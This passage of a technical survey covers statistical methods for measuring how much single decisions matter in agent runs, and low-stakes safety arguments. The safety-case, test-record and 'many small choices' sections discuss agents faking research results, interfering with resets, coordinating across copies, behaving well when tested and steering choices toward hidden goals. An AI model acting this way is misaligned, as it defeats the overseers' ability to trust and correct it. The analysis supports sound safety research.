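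An engineer therefore needs to know how close the actions are before choosing an interval, and near a tie the data can't determine that. Statisticians call this problem *nonregularity*. James Robins analyzed it in 2004 for medical treatment plans, and *Dynamic treatment regimes* (Laber, Lizotte and colleagues, 2014) describes how it spreads from one decision to an earlier one. The paper's example is a trial for children with ADHD, who start with either behavioral therapy or a low dose of medication. Children who don't respond then get either more of the same treatment or both treatments together. The value of starting with medication depends on the best second treatment, so if the two second treatments are about equally good, the estimate for the first decision is biased too.

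Laber and colleagues explain that no estimator can avoid this bias in every case, even with very large samples. The bias gets smaller as data accumulate, but so does the random error, so the ratio of bias to error may not fall. Methods that shrink small differences toward zero reduce the bias at an exact tie but can perform arbitrarily badly near a tie. The problem also arises whenever the difference is small compared with the noise, which they expect in most clinical trials.

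The same is probably true of most decisions in a long task. If the choice of action usually matters little, the best and second-best actions are usually close in value. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) warns that the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works poorly in these conditions. Laber and colleagues propose an adaptive interval meant to stay reliable near ties. In *Comment on "Dynamic treatment regimes"* (2014), Goldberg, Song and colleagues suggest smoothing the maximum, or reporting a different measure of value that avoids the problem.

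A cruder method works whether or not there are ties. The engineer widens the interval for every action until all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence. The largest possible spread is then the highest upper limit minus the lowest lower limit. With six equally good wordings and 390 runs of each (2,340 in total), this would typically show only that the spread is below about 0.16. Certifying a difference between two named actions, with the agent's own policy finishing the run, is much easier because it involves only ordinary averages.

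### True criticality and safety margins

Grushin and colleagues wanted a guarantee that an overseer could use while an agent is running. They begin with a slow measurement called *true criticality*, the expected loss if the agent takes n random actions in a row, starting at time t:

c(t, n) = E[R | the agent follows its policy] − E[R | n random actions, then its policy].

The random actions have equal probabilities. For the research agent and n = 1, the criticality of picking a source is 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24, and the criticality of wording the note is 0. The criticality of deciding whether to check is also 0, because this agent already checks half the time, so choosing at random changes nothing. If deleting the work counts as a third option in that decision, its criticality rises to 0.27.

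Grushin and colleagues prefer this measure to the variance of outcomes because it shows how much an agent would lose by ignoring the policy. In their example, the policy's choice among 21 actions earns 100 points and each of the other 20 loses 100. A random action scores about 190 points less than the policy's choice on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the 21 actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action scores only 100 points less on average, although the variance is about twice as high.

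They estimate true criticality by replay:

1. Play the game to time t and save the state.
2. Let the agent play on normally, and record its discounted score.
3. Restore the state, take n random actions, let the agent resume, and record the score again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the 95% interval for the average loss extends no more than 0.2 either way, with at least ten trials.

Step 2 needs only one run because the games contain no randomness. The stopping rule in step 4 can end sampling too soon when large losses are rare. If random actions cost 10 points in 5% of trials and nothing otherwise, there is a 60% chance that ten trials will show no loss. The measured variation would then be zero, and the procedure would stop with an estimate of 0 even though the true criticality is 0.5.

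Because replay is too slow during a game, Grushin and colleagues link true criticality to a proxy. The proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values for agents trained with APE-X, and between the highest and lowest log probabilities of the actions for agents trained with A3C. They ran 1,000 games for each agent and measured one moment in each. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the proxy's range evenly, since high values are rare.

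At every chosen moment, they measured true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They then smoothed the results and found, for each proxy value and number of actions, the level that true criticality falls below in 95% of cases. The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which this level, and the level for every smaller number tested, stays within a tolerance that the user sets. The smaller numbers have to be checked too because, for one Pong agent, 16 random actions sometimes did more harm than 32.

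An overseer can look up the proxy's value in the resulting table and learn, for example, that the agent can probably make four random moves without an expected loss of more than one point. Collecting the data for four agents took about a week on a desktop computer, and producing the tables took seconds.

### How well the margins worked

Two of the agents played Pong almost perfectly, and the other two played Beamrider, a shooting game, at an intermediate level. The proxy predicted true criticality only loosely, and for the A3C agent in Pong it seemed to underestimate some important situations. Grushin and colleagues argue that a noisy proxy still gives a valid margin, because the 95% level rises to cover the cases the proxy misses. However, a poor proxy makes safe situations look dangerous.

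They checked the 95% level on held-out data, building each agent's curves from 760 moments and testing them on another 200. Across the four agents and six numbers of random actions, the bound held between 93% and 100% of the time, falling below 95% in six of the 24 cases. With 200 test moments, a true rate of 95% could easily produce a measured rate of 93%, so this is good evidence that the bound is about right on average.

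It is weaker evidence for any particular proxy value. The paper roughly estimates the effective sample at each value as between 35 and 51 moments. With so few, a level meant to hold 95% of the time might hold only 85% to 87%. Grushin and colleagues don't consider this calculation reliable and rely on the held-out test instead. They also left out the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values when building the curves, because data there were sparse. The bounds therefore have the least support at these values, where an overseer would most want them to be reliable.

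For Beamrider, they also looked at the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed, in 100 games per agent. These are the average margins for two tolerances:

| Agent | Tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
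| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below average four steps before a loss. The APE-X agent's margins were still about average then and fell only in the last two steps. The finding that 5% of moments contained 47% of losses comes from the A3C agent, and the figure for the APE-X agent was 22%. Both are far better than the 5% expected from random selection, but they describe the proxy just before the ship was destroyed. An alarm one step ahead may be too late for a person to help, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could have saved the ship.

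These losses also expose a problem with the definition. True criticality compares random actions with what the agent would have done, so it is low or even negative when the agent is about to make a mistake. If the research agent picked the wrong source 99 times in 100, its probability of success would be 0.206, and picking at random would raise it to 0.5. The decision's criticality would be −0.29, when a warning would require a high value. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the proxy is usually still high, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. The results for the A3C agent support this, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it and can't protect against a proxy that stays low.

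The guarantee is approximate and applies to one agent in situations like those in its calibration games. Among moments with a given proxy value, about 95% have an expected loss from random actions below the bound. The guarantee does not limit the loss in the other 5%, which would be about 50 moments in a game of 1,000 steps. Because the bound is on expected loss, the actual loss can exceed it through bad luck. Real mistakes may also differ from random ones, for example if an attacker chooses them or the agent keeps repeating the same one.

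### Randomizing every decision

Grushin and colleagues could restore a game as often as they liked. Researchers who study people can't do that, but they can still get valid intervals for decisions made hundreds of times in ordinary life. They use a *micro-randomized trial*, in which a program chooses at random, with known probabilities, at every decision point.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. The analysis covered 37 people over 42 days. Five times a day, the app sent a suggestion to be active with probability 0.6 and otherwise did nothing, which gave 210 decision points per person and 7,770 in total. The app never sent a suggestion when someone seemed to be driving or was already walking. The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes.

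The trial estimates what Qian and colleagues call a *causal excursion effect*. The app follows its normal schedule up to some point and then departs from it, either to send a suggestion or to send nothing. The effect is the average difference in the outcome between these two departures. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, show that it equals the average of

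A × Y / p − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − p),

where Y is the outcome, A is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability of sending one given everything that had happened before. Each result counts more if the choice that led to it was unlikely.

This weighting removes the misleading correlation in the earlier example, where a useless check seemed harmful because the research agent mostly checked hard questions. After weighting, hard and easy questions count equally in both groups, both success rates are 80%, and the estimated effect is 0. The method requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. An option with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of 1,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

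Boruvka and colleagues reduce the noise by also predicting the outcome from the person's history. They prove that even if this prediction is wrong, the estimate approaches the right value as the number of people grows, as long as the model of the effect is right. This is useful because the history soon contains hundreds of variables, too many for anyone to model correctly. The confidence intervals rely on large samples, so Qian and colleagues recommend a correction for trials with fewer than about 50 people.

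In HeartSteps, a suggestion increased the number of steps by about 14% on average, with a 95% interval from about −1% to 31%. Even with thousands of random choices, there was still some doubt about whether suggestions worked at all. The effect clearly faded with time, from about 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through the study. Walking suggestions also seemed to work better at home or at work than elsewhere (p = 0.049), but this was one of several secondary comparisons and wouldn't be significant after correcting for even two tests.

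### A kind of decision, not one instance

None of this shows whether one particular suggestion made a person walk. The app either sent it or didn't, so nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. The trial can only average over many occasions, and the average can hide opposite effects. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* found that a week of activity notifications added about 165 steps a day for people who had averaged 5,625 the week before, but reduced the count by about 60 for people who had averaged 12,100. Dividing the data by context makes the guarantee more specific, but it still applies to a kind of occasion rather than a single decision.

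With a software agent, replay can certify the average importance of a decision in one state, because an engineer can restore that state and try both actions hundreds of times. Micro-randomization is more useful when the engineer can't restore the state, as with an agent that sends real emails or edits a live website. The software could flip a coin at each step to decide whether the agent must verify its work before continuing.

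This would also take far fewer runs. In a 100-step task, about half the runs would include a verification at any given step, so every run would provide evidence about all 100 steps. About 1,870 runs would supply the 930 per option that the Bonferroni correction requires, compared with 187,000 for separate replays. But the saving comes from answering a broader question. The result for step 40, for example, may average over runs where that step is a web search and runs where it is a final edit.

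It also averages over the coin flips at all the other steps, so the policy in the trial isn't quite the agent's usual one. Qian and colleagues make the same point about HeartSteps, where a suggestion might do much less for people who receive four a day than for people who receive one every other day. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the probabilities used in a trial alongside the estimated effect. For an agent, a verification at one step may look almost worthless only because a coin flip had already triggered one at the step before.

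## Showing that no single decision matters too much

Certifying the importance of one decision can take hundreds of runs, and a deployed agent may make millions of decisions. A developer could avoid ranking them all by showing that none of them can do much damage. Individual mistakes would then be tolerable, as long as someone notices them and retrains the agent before the damage adds up.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined this *low-stakes* setting in 2021. In such a setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behavior over a long period matters. The formal definition uses four quantities:

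- Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step. *Aligned* means roughly that it does what its developers want.
- ρ is a limit on how much one output can matter. At every step, Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′) is at most ρ for any two outputs y and y′.
- k is the delay before retraining. By step t + k, the system has learned from everything up to step t.
- T is the total number of steps.

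The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's, which means that the loss is at most some constant times ρk√T.

So ρ is a limit on the Q-value spread that has to hold at every decision, with an aligned continuation policy. Despite the drawbacks of assuming an ideal continuation, this choice makes the losses from separate decisions add up exactly. Let yₜ be the system's actual output and y*ₜ the aligned one. Outputting yₜ and then behaving well is worth the same, on average, as behaving well from step t + 1 onward, so the terms in between cancel and

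total loss = Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

For example, an ideal research agent would pick the right source, check its answer, and succeed 90% of the time. An agent that picks the right source but skips the check would succeed 70% of the time. It loses nothing at the first decision, and the whole drop of 20 percentage points comes from the last decision, where it skips the check.

Each term is at most ρ, so a system that never learned could lose up to ρT. Retraining is supposed to reduce this to the order of ρk√T. If the system faces new kinds of situations, it may do badly for a while before it learns from them. Online learning theory guarantees that the loss grows no faster than √T when the training problem is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Christiano argues less formally that imperfect training would hold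 back an aligned model too, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. The argument also needs a training signal that scores decisions correctly, because retraining won't fix a mistake that nobody recognizes.

### How long the guarantee takes to become useful

Suppose an ordinary step is worth v, one decision can lose 10v, and k is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the loss is at most 10v × 1,000 × √T = 10,000v√T. The total value is vT, so the share lost is at most 10,000/√T.

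| Steps | Largest loss, as a share of total value |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 100% |
| 10 billion | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 1% |

An agent that took one step per second would need about 32,000 years to reach a trillion steps. Running more copies on the same retraining schedule would lengthen the wait, because the copies would also make more decisions before each update. Ten times as many copies would raise k to 10,000 and the required number of steps to 100 trillion, so the wait would be ten times as long. Faster retraining would shorten the wait greatly, since with k = 10 the limit would fall to 1% after 100 million steps.

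The actual loss could be much smaller than the limit, but a developer who wants to rely on the guarantee needs a very small ρk.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the low-stakes condition to argue that a future AI system is safe. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a model of human judgment decides who wins. If this works, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.

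A low error rate is little comfort if one error can cause a disaster, so the deployment has to limit the damage:

- The agent works in an offline datacenter, where it can do what it likes for a fixed period such as 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter.
- The questions concern AI research and exclude value judgments, because human judges are more likely to be biased about those.
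- Training continues throughout, using debates about the agent's answers and actions.
- A checker debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues use Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, instead of estimating ρ. They argue that the agent is unlikely to take that many bad actions before the next reset, and they cautiously assume that every error is the worst possible. Their evidence for Z would come from threat modeling, in which experts work out how an attack could happen, but the sketch doesn't include a value for Z.

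The error rate alone gives a weak guarantee. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, ε is 1% and Z is 20. If the errors are independent, the agent makes about ten on average and reaches 20 in only about 0.3% of periods. But an agent that takes exactly 20 bad actions in half of the periods and none in the rest has the same 1% error rate, and it succeeds half the time. Buhl and colleagues recognize that errors could be coordinated, so their argument relies heavily on the resets. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, which would reduce Z.

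They also give a version of Christiano's formula that allows for imperfect training:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The second term grows as fast as the total value does, so waiting longer doesn't reduce its share. With ρ = 10v and ε′ = 1%, it permits a loss of 10% forever. Getting that down to 1% would take an error rate of one in 1,000.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They also expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to fall outside the low-stakes setting. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do useful alignment research in that setting.

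### What a clean test record can show

Testing might seem a more solid basis for the claim than expert judgment. Suppose an agent makes n independent decisions and none of them does harm. If the probability of harm were p, a clean record would occur with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials:

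p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is known as the *rule of three*. After ten runs without harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 26%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition for this reason. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of a side effect in a trial doesn't mean the drug can't cause it.

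A limit of 3/n allows many harmful decisions in a long deployment. After 3,000 test decisions with no harm, the harm rate could still be one in 1,000, or about 1,000 harmful decisions in a deployment of a million. For the limit to imply at most a 1% chance of any harm during deployment, the test would need about 300 times as many decisions as the deployment.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean record is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean record on 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark, is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. If the rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of ten. Kaur reasonably concludes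 that benchmarks are informative about common harms but far too small for rare ones.

Actively searching for harmful behavior can be much more efficient. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure draws out harmful behavior 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from a safe one. A single attempt that fails to draw it out then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would when comparing rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But this calculation requires knowing both percentages, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well on purpose.

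Even a perfect estimate of the harm rate wouldn't establish the low-stakes condition, because ρ limits the *size* of the harm. *ANI-Gamut* records the size of any damage separately, but a clean record contains no damage to measure. A clean record also doesn't cover actions that the agent could have taken but didn't. For example, there is a 74% chance that 300 attempts by the research agent would contain no deletion, but the agent could still press the delete button, so the gap between the best and worst actions would still be 0.9.

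The condition also has to hold at every decision, including kinds that never came up in testing. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, few appeared irreversible and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures describe typical use, but the study judged each call in isolation, and Anthropic cautions that a single error can still have significant consequences. Even if none of the million calls had been catastrophic, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 3,000 catastrophes in a billion calls.

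### Limits built into the environment

A developer can control the size of the harm more directly by removing the delete button, keeping backups or capping how much the agent can spend. A payment system that rejects every transfer above $100 limits the loss from any single transfer. Unlike a test result, this limit applies to actions the agent has never taken, and it still holds after retraining changes the agent's behavior.

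A cap on the loss per run and a set of test runs without losses can together limit the expected loss. If each run can lose at most $100, and 3,000 test runs lose nothing, the expected loss is at most $100 × 3/3,000, or 10 cents per run. Without the cap, the test runs would put no limit on the expected loss.

But a limit prevents only the harms its designers thought of, and only while it works. An agent that can make unlimited $100 transfers can still empty the account. The offline datacenter prevents the agent from sending emails, but the company still reads the agent's papers and may act on them. How much damage one false paper could do depends on what the company uses it for, so making the datacenter more secure won't limit that damage.

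Resets can also make test results more informative. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study dangerous tasks that require an agent to pass k milestones in order. Let p be the chance of passing each milestone in one attempt, and B the number of attempts that the agent gets. When success is rare, the probability of finishing the task is approximately

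- Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning;
- (Bp)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps its progress.

Suppose a task has four milestones and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability p = 0.01. By exact calculation, the chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million if each failure erases all progress, and 1.8% if the agent keeps its progress. The same test results therefore support very different claims in the two cases. For example, if an evaluator tests each of four milestones ten times and the agent fails every time, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of finishing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only for up to ten attempts if the agent keeps it.

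This is good support for resetting the datacenter, but it assumes that the success probabilities measured in testing are upper limits in deployment after every possible history. That is a strong assumption, and the test doesn't check it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why an average isn't enough. Suppose a hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in 1% of deployments and fail in the rest. An agent then passes two milestones in a row 1% of the time, whereas it would do so only 0.01% of the time if the attempts were independent. A model that behaves well until it sees some rare signal would have this pattern.

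### Many small choices with the same purpose

An agent can also do harm without making any decision that looks bad. *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI adviser that helps researchers choose experiments. Each piece of advice is sound, but the adviser systematically fails to mention problems the researchers have overlooked. Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer, and a misaligned system could choose among them to serve a hidden goal over many requests.

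Tests of single decisions would almost certainly miss harm that is spread across many of them. Suppose 100 choices each lower a project's chance of success by half a percentage point, and together they lower it from 75% to 25%. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, detecting one of these effects would take about 157,000 runs per action. Comparing the agent's whole pattern of choices with an honest agent's would take about 12 runs of each. But this requires an honest agent of similar ability, and a developer who had one would probably use that agent instead.

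The proposed remedy is a two-player game that makes the system's choices hard to steer. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers as evil. Alice gives an answer and wins if the rule doesn't flag it. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that scores just as well and isn't flagged. Alice can't predict the rule, so her best strategy is to vary her answers among the good ones, which makes it difficult for her to pursue one hidden goal consistently.

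The initial aim is only to limit bad answers to half of the total, and the proof that this works assumes unlimited computing power and a good alternative near every bad answer. One commenter doubted that the approach could ever reduce the share of bad answers from half to nearly zero, and preferred to penalize the system for departing from what a careful human would have done. The proposal's defenders replied that preventing coordination doesn't require eliminating every bad answer, and that a human comparison might not be available for work beyond human ability. Neither side had experimental results for the game.

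Small errors can also accumulate without any hidden goal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that help to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe. Suppose ten papers each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it once in ten billion times. If they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-written research is especially prone to shared errors because the agents have the same weights and training data. The sandbox may therefore make each research action low-stakes, but the decision to deploy the next system, which the company bases on that research, is high-stakes, and retraining can't undo it if the system turns out to be dangerous.

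Christiano never claimed that low stakes guarantee a good outcome. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand the steps' combined effect. A later note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, adds that preventing catastrophic single actions isn't necessarily strictly harder than the low-stakes problem, because a system could avoid every such action and still do great harm in small steps.

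## Measuring importance in long language-model agent runs

Researchers developed many of these measures on games, where they can list every move, save the position and restart from it exactly. All three are harder with a language-model agent that spends hours editing files, browsing the web and writing to people.

### What changes from a game to an agent

An evaluator can't list everything a language model might write, let alone find the worst option, so it has to sample alternatives. Many of these samples will be the same action in different words. Bogdan et al. filtered out such paraphrases. Du et al. object that the estimate then becomes very noisy when the model is nearly certain what to do, because almost no samples remain. If 2% of samples differ in meaning, it takes about 500 samples to get ten that do. He et al. resample the action at steps where the agent's choice varies and force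 a different action at steps where it doesn't. This gives every step a score, but the scores aren't fully comparable, since a forced action may be one the agent would never take.

A replay also has to restore everything that the action could affect. Files are easy to copy, but websites change, and a colleague who has read an email will remember it. Meng and colleagues, who train search agents, save the conversation, the tools' internal state, the identity of the search index and the state of the random-number generators. They say that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or an emulator. They also prove that if the probabilities of what happens after the restoration are within a total variation distance δ of the correct ones, the measured difference between two actions is off by at most 2δ. A discrepancy of 5% could therefore create a false effect of 10 percentage points.

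A long conversation can become too long for a model to read at once, and the agent's software may then replace older messages with a summary. He et al. treat this as a failure of their method, because the transcript is no longer enough to reconstruct what the model saw. An engineer can still replay a step if the software saved the exact text the model received.

A model may respond differently to the same prompt even with greedy decoding (a *temperature* of zero), which should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City".

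The differences come from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds up numbers, which slightly changes the totals. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines, an AI company, rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. A customer who rents a model can't make this change. The rounding adds only a little noise to averages over many replays, but it can spoil an attempt to repeat one particular run with the same random draws.

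A model update can matter much more. Suppose the new version's choices at each step are within a total variation distance ε of the old version's. Meng and colleagues prove that the probability of success after a given action can then change by up to

1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ,

where L is the number of decisions still to come. If ε is 1%, the limit is 15 percentage points with 16 decisions left and 63 points with 100 left. This is a worst case, since most changes in wording won't affect the result. But it means that a measurement made early in a long run may soon be out of date.

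Altered runs also move away from the original quickly. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that picks from a list of the actions available on a live website. They removed the action it had chosen at the first step and ran the agent again. At the next step, it made the same choice as in the original run only 28% of the time. The pages reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means they contain exactly the same words. Some of this difference would probably have occurred without the change, because websites and models vary, and the figures include no unaltered rerun for comparison.

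When runs diverge, their final scores can still be compared, but a step's direct effect is harder to isolate because the recorded later actions may no longer be possible. For example, a click on a "Shop" link can't be repeated on a page without that link.

Agents can also compensate for a change. Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the model's internal representation of the list of actions at steps where the model had chosen a valid action. In half of those steps, the agent had used the same item earlier and recovered it from its history. A test that removes one copy of some information can therefore show no effect even though the agent needs that information. Longer runs contain more copies and give the agent more opportunities to repair a mistake.

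### Measuring the same decisions twice

Haiyue Zhang tested how well replay works on a language-model agent by measuring the same decisions twice. The agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, carried out household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. Zhang took 43 recorded runs and chose four turns spread across each one, or 172 in total. At each turn, the agent restarted from the restored state with either its recorded action or one of four alternatives and then finished the task, 16 times per action. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new random numbers, for a total of

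172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

The effect of a recorded action is its success rate minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. Like Meng and colleagues, Zhang reran the recorded action instead of using its original result. The game has a list of valid commands, which avoids the problem of paraphrases. But the audit covers only turns where the agent produced four different valid alternatives, so it leaves out decisions where the agent almost always chose the same action.

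If replay is reliable, the two sets of continuations should give similar effects. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while the *Spearman correlation* compares only their order. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. These are the results when the first set used 1, 3, 8 or 16 continuations per action and the second always used 16:

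| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman | Average difference between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With more continuations, the sizes of the effects agreed much better, but their order agreed only slightly better. This is probably because a few turns had large effects, which are enough to produce a high Pearson correlation, while most effects were close to zero and their order was largely chance. Replay of this kind might find the few biggest effects, but a ranking of all 172 turns would be unreliable. The ranking was somewhat better within a single run. The two sets agreed on the order of 103 of the 150 pairs of turns that were not tied in either set, or 69%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another 108 pairs were tied in at least one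 set.

Only three of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero, even with 16 continuations per action. The confidence intervals are conservative, with a median width of 0.589. Even if all 80 continuations from a turn failed, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.28. The other 169 decisions may also have mattered, but 80 continuations per turn were too few to tell.

### Do cheaper scores agree with replay?

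Zhang also compared replay with two scores that need less compute. One was an adapted version of Tan and colleagues' hindsight score, which measures how likely an action looks once the outcome is known. The other came from a judge, a model with 72 billion parameters that rated each turn −1, 0 or 1. This comparison used older replays with only three continuations per action.

The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.11 for the judge and 0.02 for the hindsight score. Zhang then shuffled the scores within each run 10,000 times. The shuffled scores rarely matched the judge's correlation (p = 0.002) but often matched the hindsight score's (p = 0.31). In a separate comparison, neither method clearly did better than a single shuffled copy of each run's scores, although using only one shuffle adds noise.

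The judge's scores therefore seem to contain some real information, but not much. The weak agreement may be partly due to the replays. Across the 172 turns, the effects from three continuations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.06 with those from 16 new ones, so even a perfect score might have agreed only weakly with the original effects. Against the newer replays, the medians rose to 0.78 for the judge and 0.20 for the hindsight score. But Zhang could calculate these for only 13 and 23 runs, respectively, because the scores or effects in the others varied too little, and both intervals extended to zero or below.

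A judge's ratings also depend on how much of the transcript it reads. He et al. found that judges of coding agents systematically changed which steps they blamed when they could see the later steps. Those later steps and the final result are partly consequences of the action being judged, so considering them can bias an estimate of that action's effect.

### Changing the action and choosing where to change it

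A score that doesn't match replay could still be useful if it showed where to intervene. Zhang used each score to pick the most suspicious of the four turns in each of the 30 failed runs. Another method picked the turn where the agent was least confident, and a control picked one at random. At the chosen turn, Zhang used the first set of continuations to find the alternative with the most successes, and the second set to measure how well that alternative worked.

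| How the turn was chosen | Success with the new action | Success when repeating the original action | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest hindsight score | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge score | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |
| At random | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |

The gain of 8.54 points has an interval from 0.6 to 20.6, so changing the action at those turns helped. But this comparison keeps the turns fixed, so changing the action at other turns might have helped just as much, as with the judges' advice on failed searches.

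The procedure achieved 10.2% at the selected turn, compared with 6.9% at a random turn. The advantage from selecting the turn is 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so it could be nothing or substantial. The two scores with identical results selected the same turn in 23 of the 30 runs, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Zhang breaks down the 8.5 points further, using the average over all four turns in place of one random choice:

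- 2.3 points come from a higher success rate with the new action than at an average turn.
- 3.8 points are the gain from changing the action at an average turn.
- 2.4 points arise because the original action did worse than usual at the chosen turns, succeeding 1.7% of the time instead of 4.1%.

Only the 2.3 points measure the benefit of choosing a better turn, and their interval also includes zero.

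In a follow-up on the same 30 runs, Zhang used the hindsight score to choose from all 1,324 eligible turns, then collected new continuations to test the choices. The agent succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 7.3% when Zhang removed the information about how the run had ended. The difference is well within the noise, so hindsight had no measurable benefit for choosing where to intervene.

### What replay would cost on a long run

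The 27,520 continuations took 28 hours on a single A100 graphics processor and generated 82 million tokens. That is affordable for a small model in a text game. Each turn needed 5 × 16 × 2 = 160 continuations, however, and the cost grows quickly if an evaluator wants to measure every step of a long run. With 1,000 steps, there would be 160,000 continuations. Each would cover half of the run on average, so the total would be equivalent to

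160 × 1,000 × ½ = 80,000 full runs.

If one run takes a day, this comes to about 219 years of agent time. Many copies can run in parallel, but each one still costs money. All these runs would give only the precision that distinguished three of Zhang's 172 effects from zero.

The computation required grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run has more steps to test and longer continuations. A 100-step run would need a hundredth of the computation of the 1,000-step run. Measuring only four steps of the 1,000-step run would also take far less computation, equivalent to about 320 full runs, but the evaluator would need a good way to choose the steps.

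### Predicting every effect and checking a few

Meng and colleagues' method, PCCC-RL, predicts the effect of every decision and replays a random selection to correct the predictions. Its estimate for a decision is

d + (S / q) × (D − d).

Here d is the prediction, q is the probability of replaying the decision, and S is 1 if the replay happens and 0 otherwise. D is the score of one new run with the recorded action minus the score of one with an alternative action. Dividing by q gives unlikely replays more weight, as in the analysis of the HeartSteps trial.

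Suppose the predicted effect of the research agent's check is 0.1, the true effect is 0.2, and q is 0.25. Three times in four, there is no replay and the estimate stays at 0.1. Otherwise, it becomes 3.7 if only the run with a check succeeds, −0.3 if both runs end the same way, and −4.3 if only the run without a check succeeds. A single estimate can fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1, but the expected value of the estimate is exactly 0.2.

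The variance of the estimate is

σ² / q + (1/q − 1) × (d − Δ)²,

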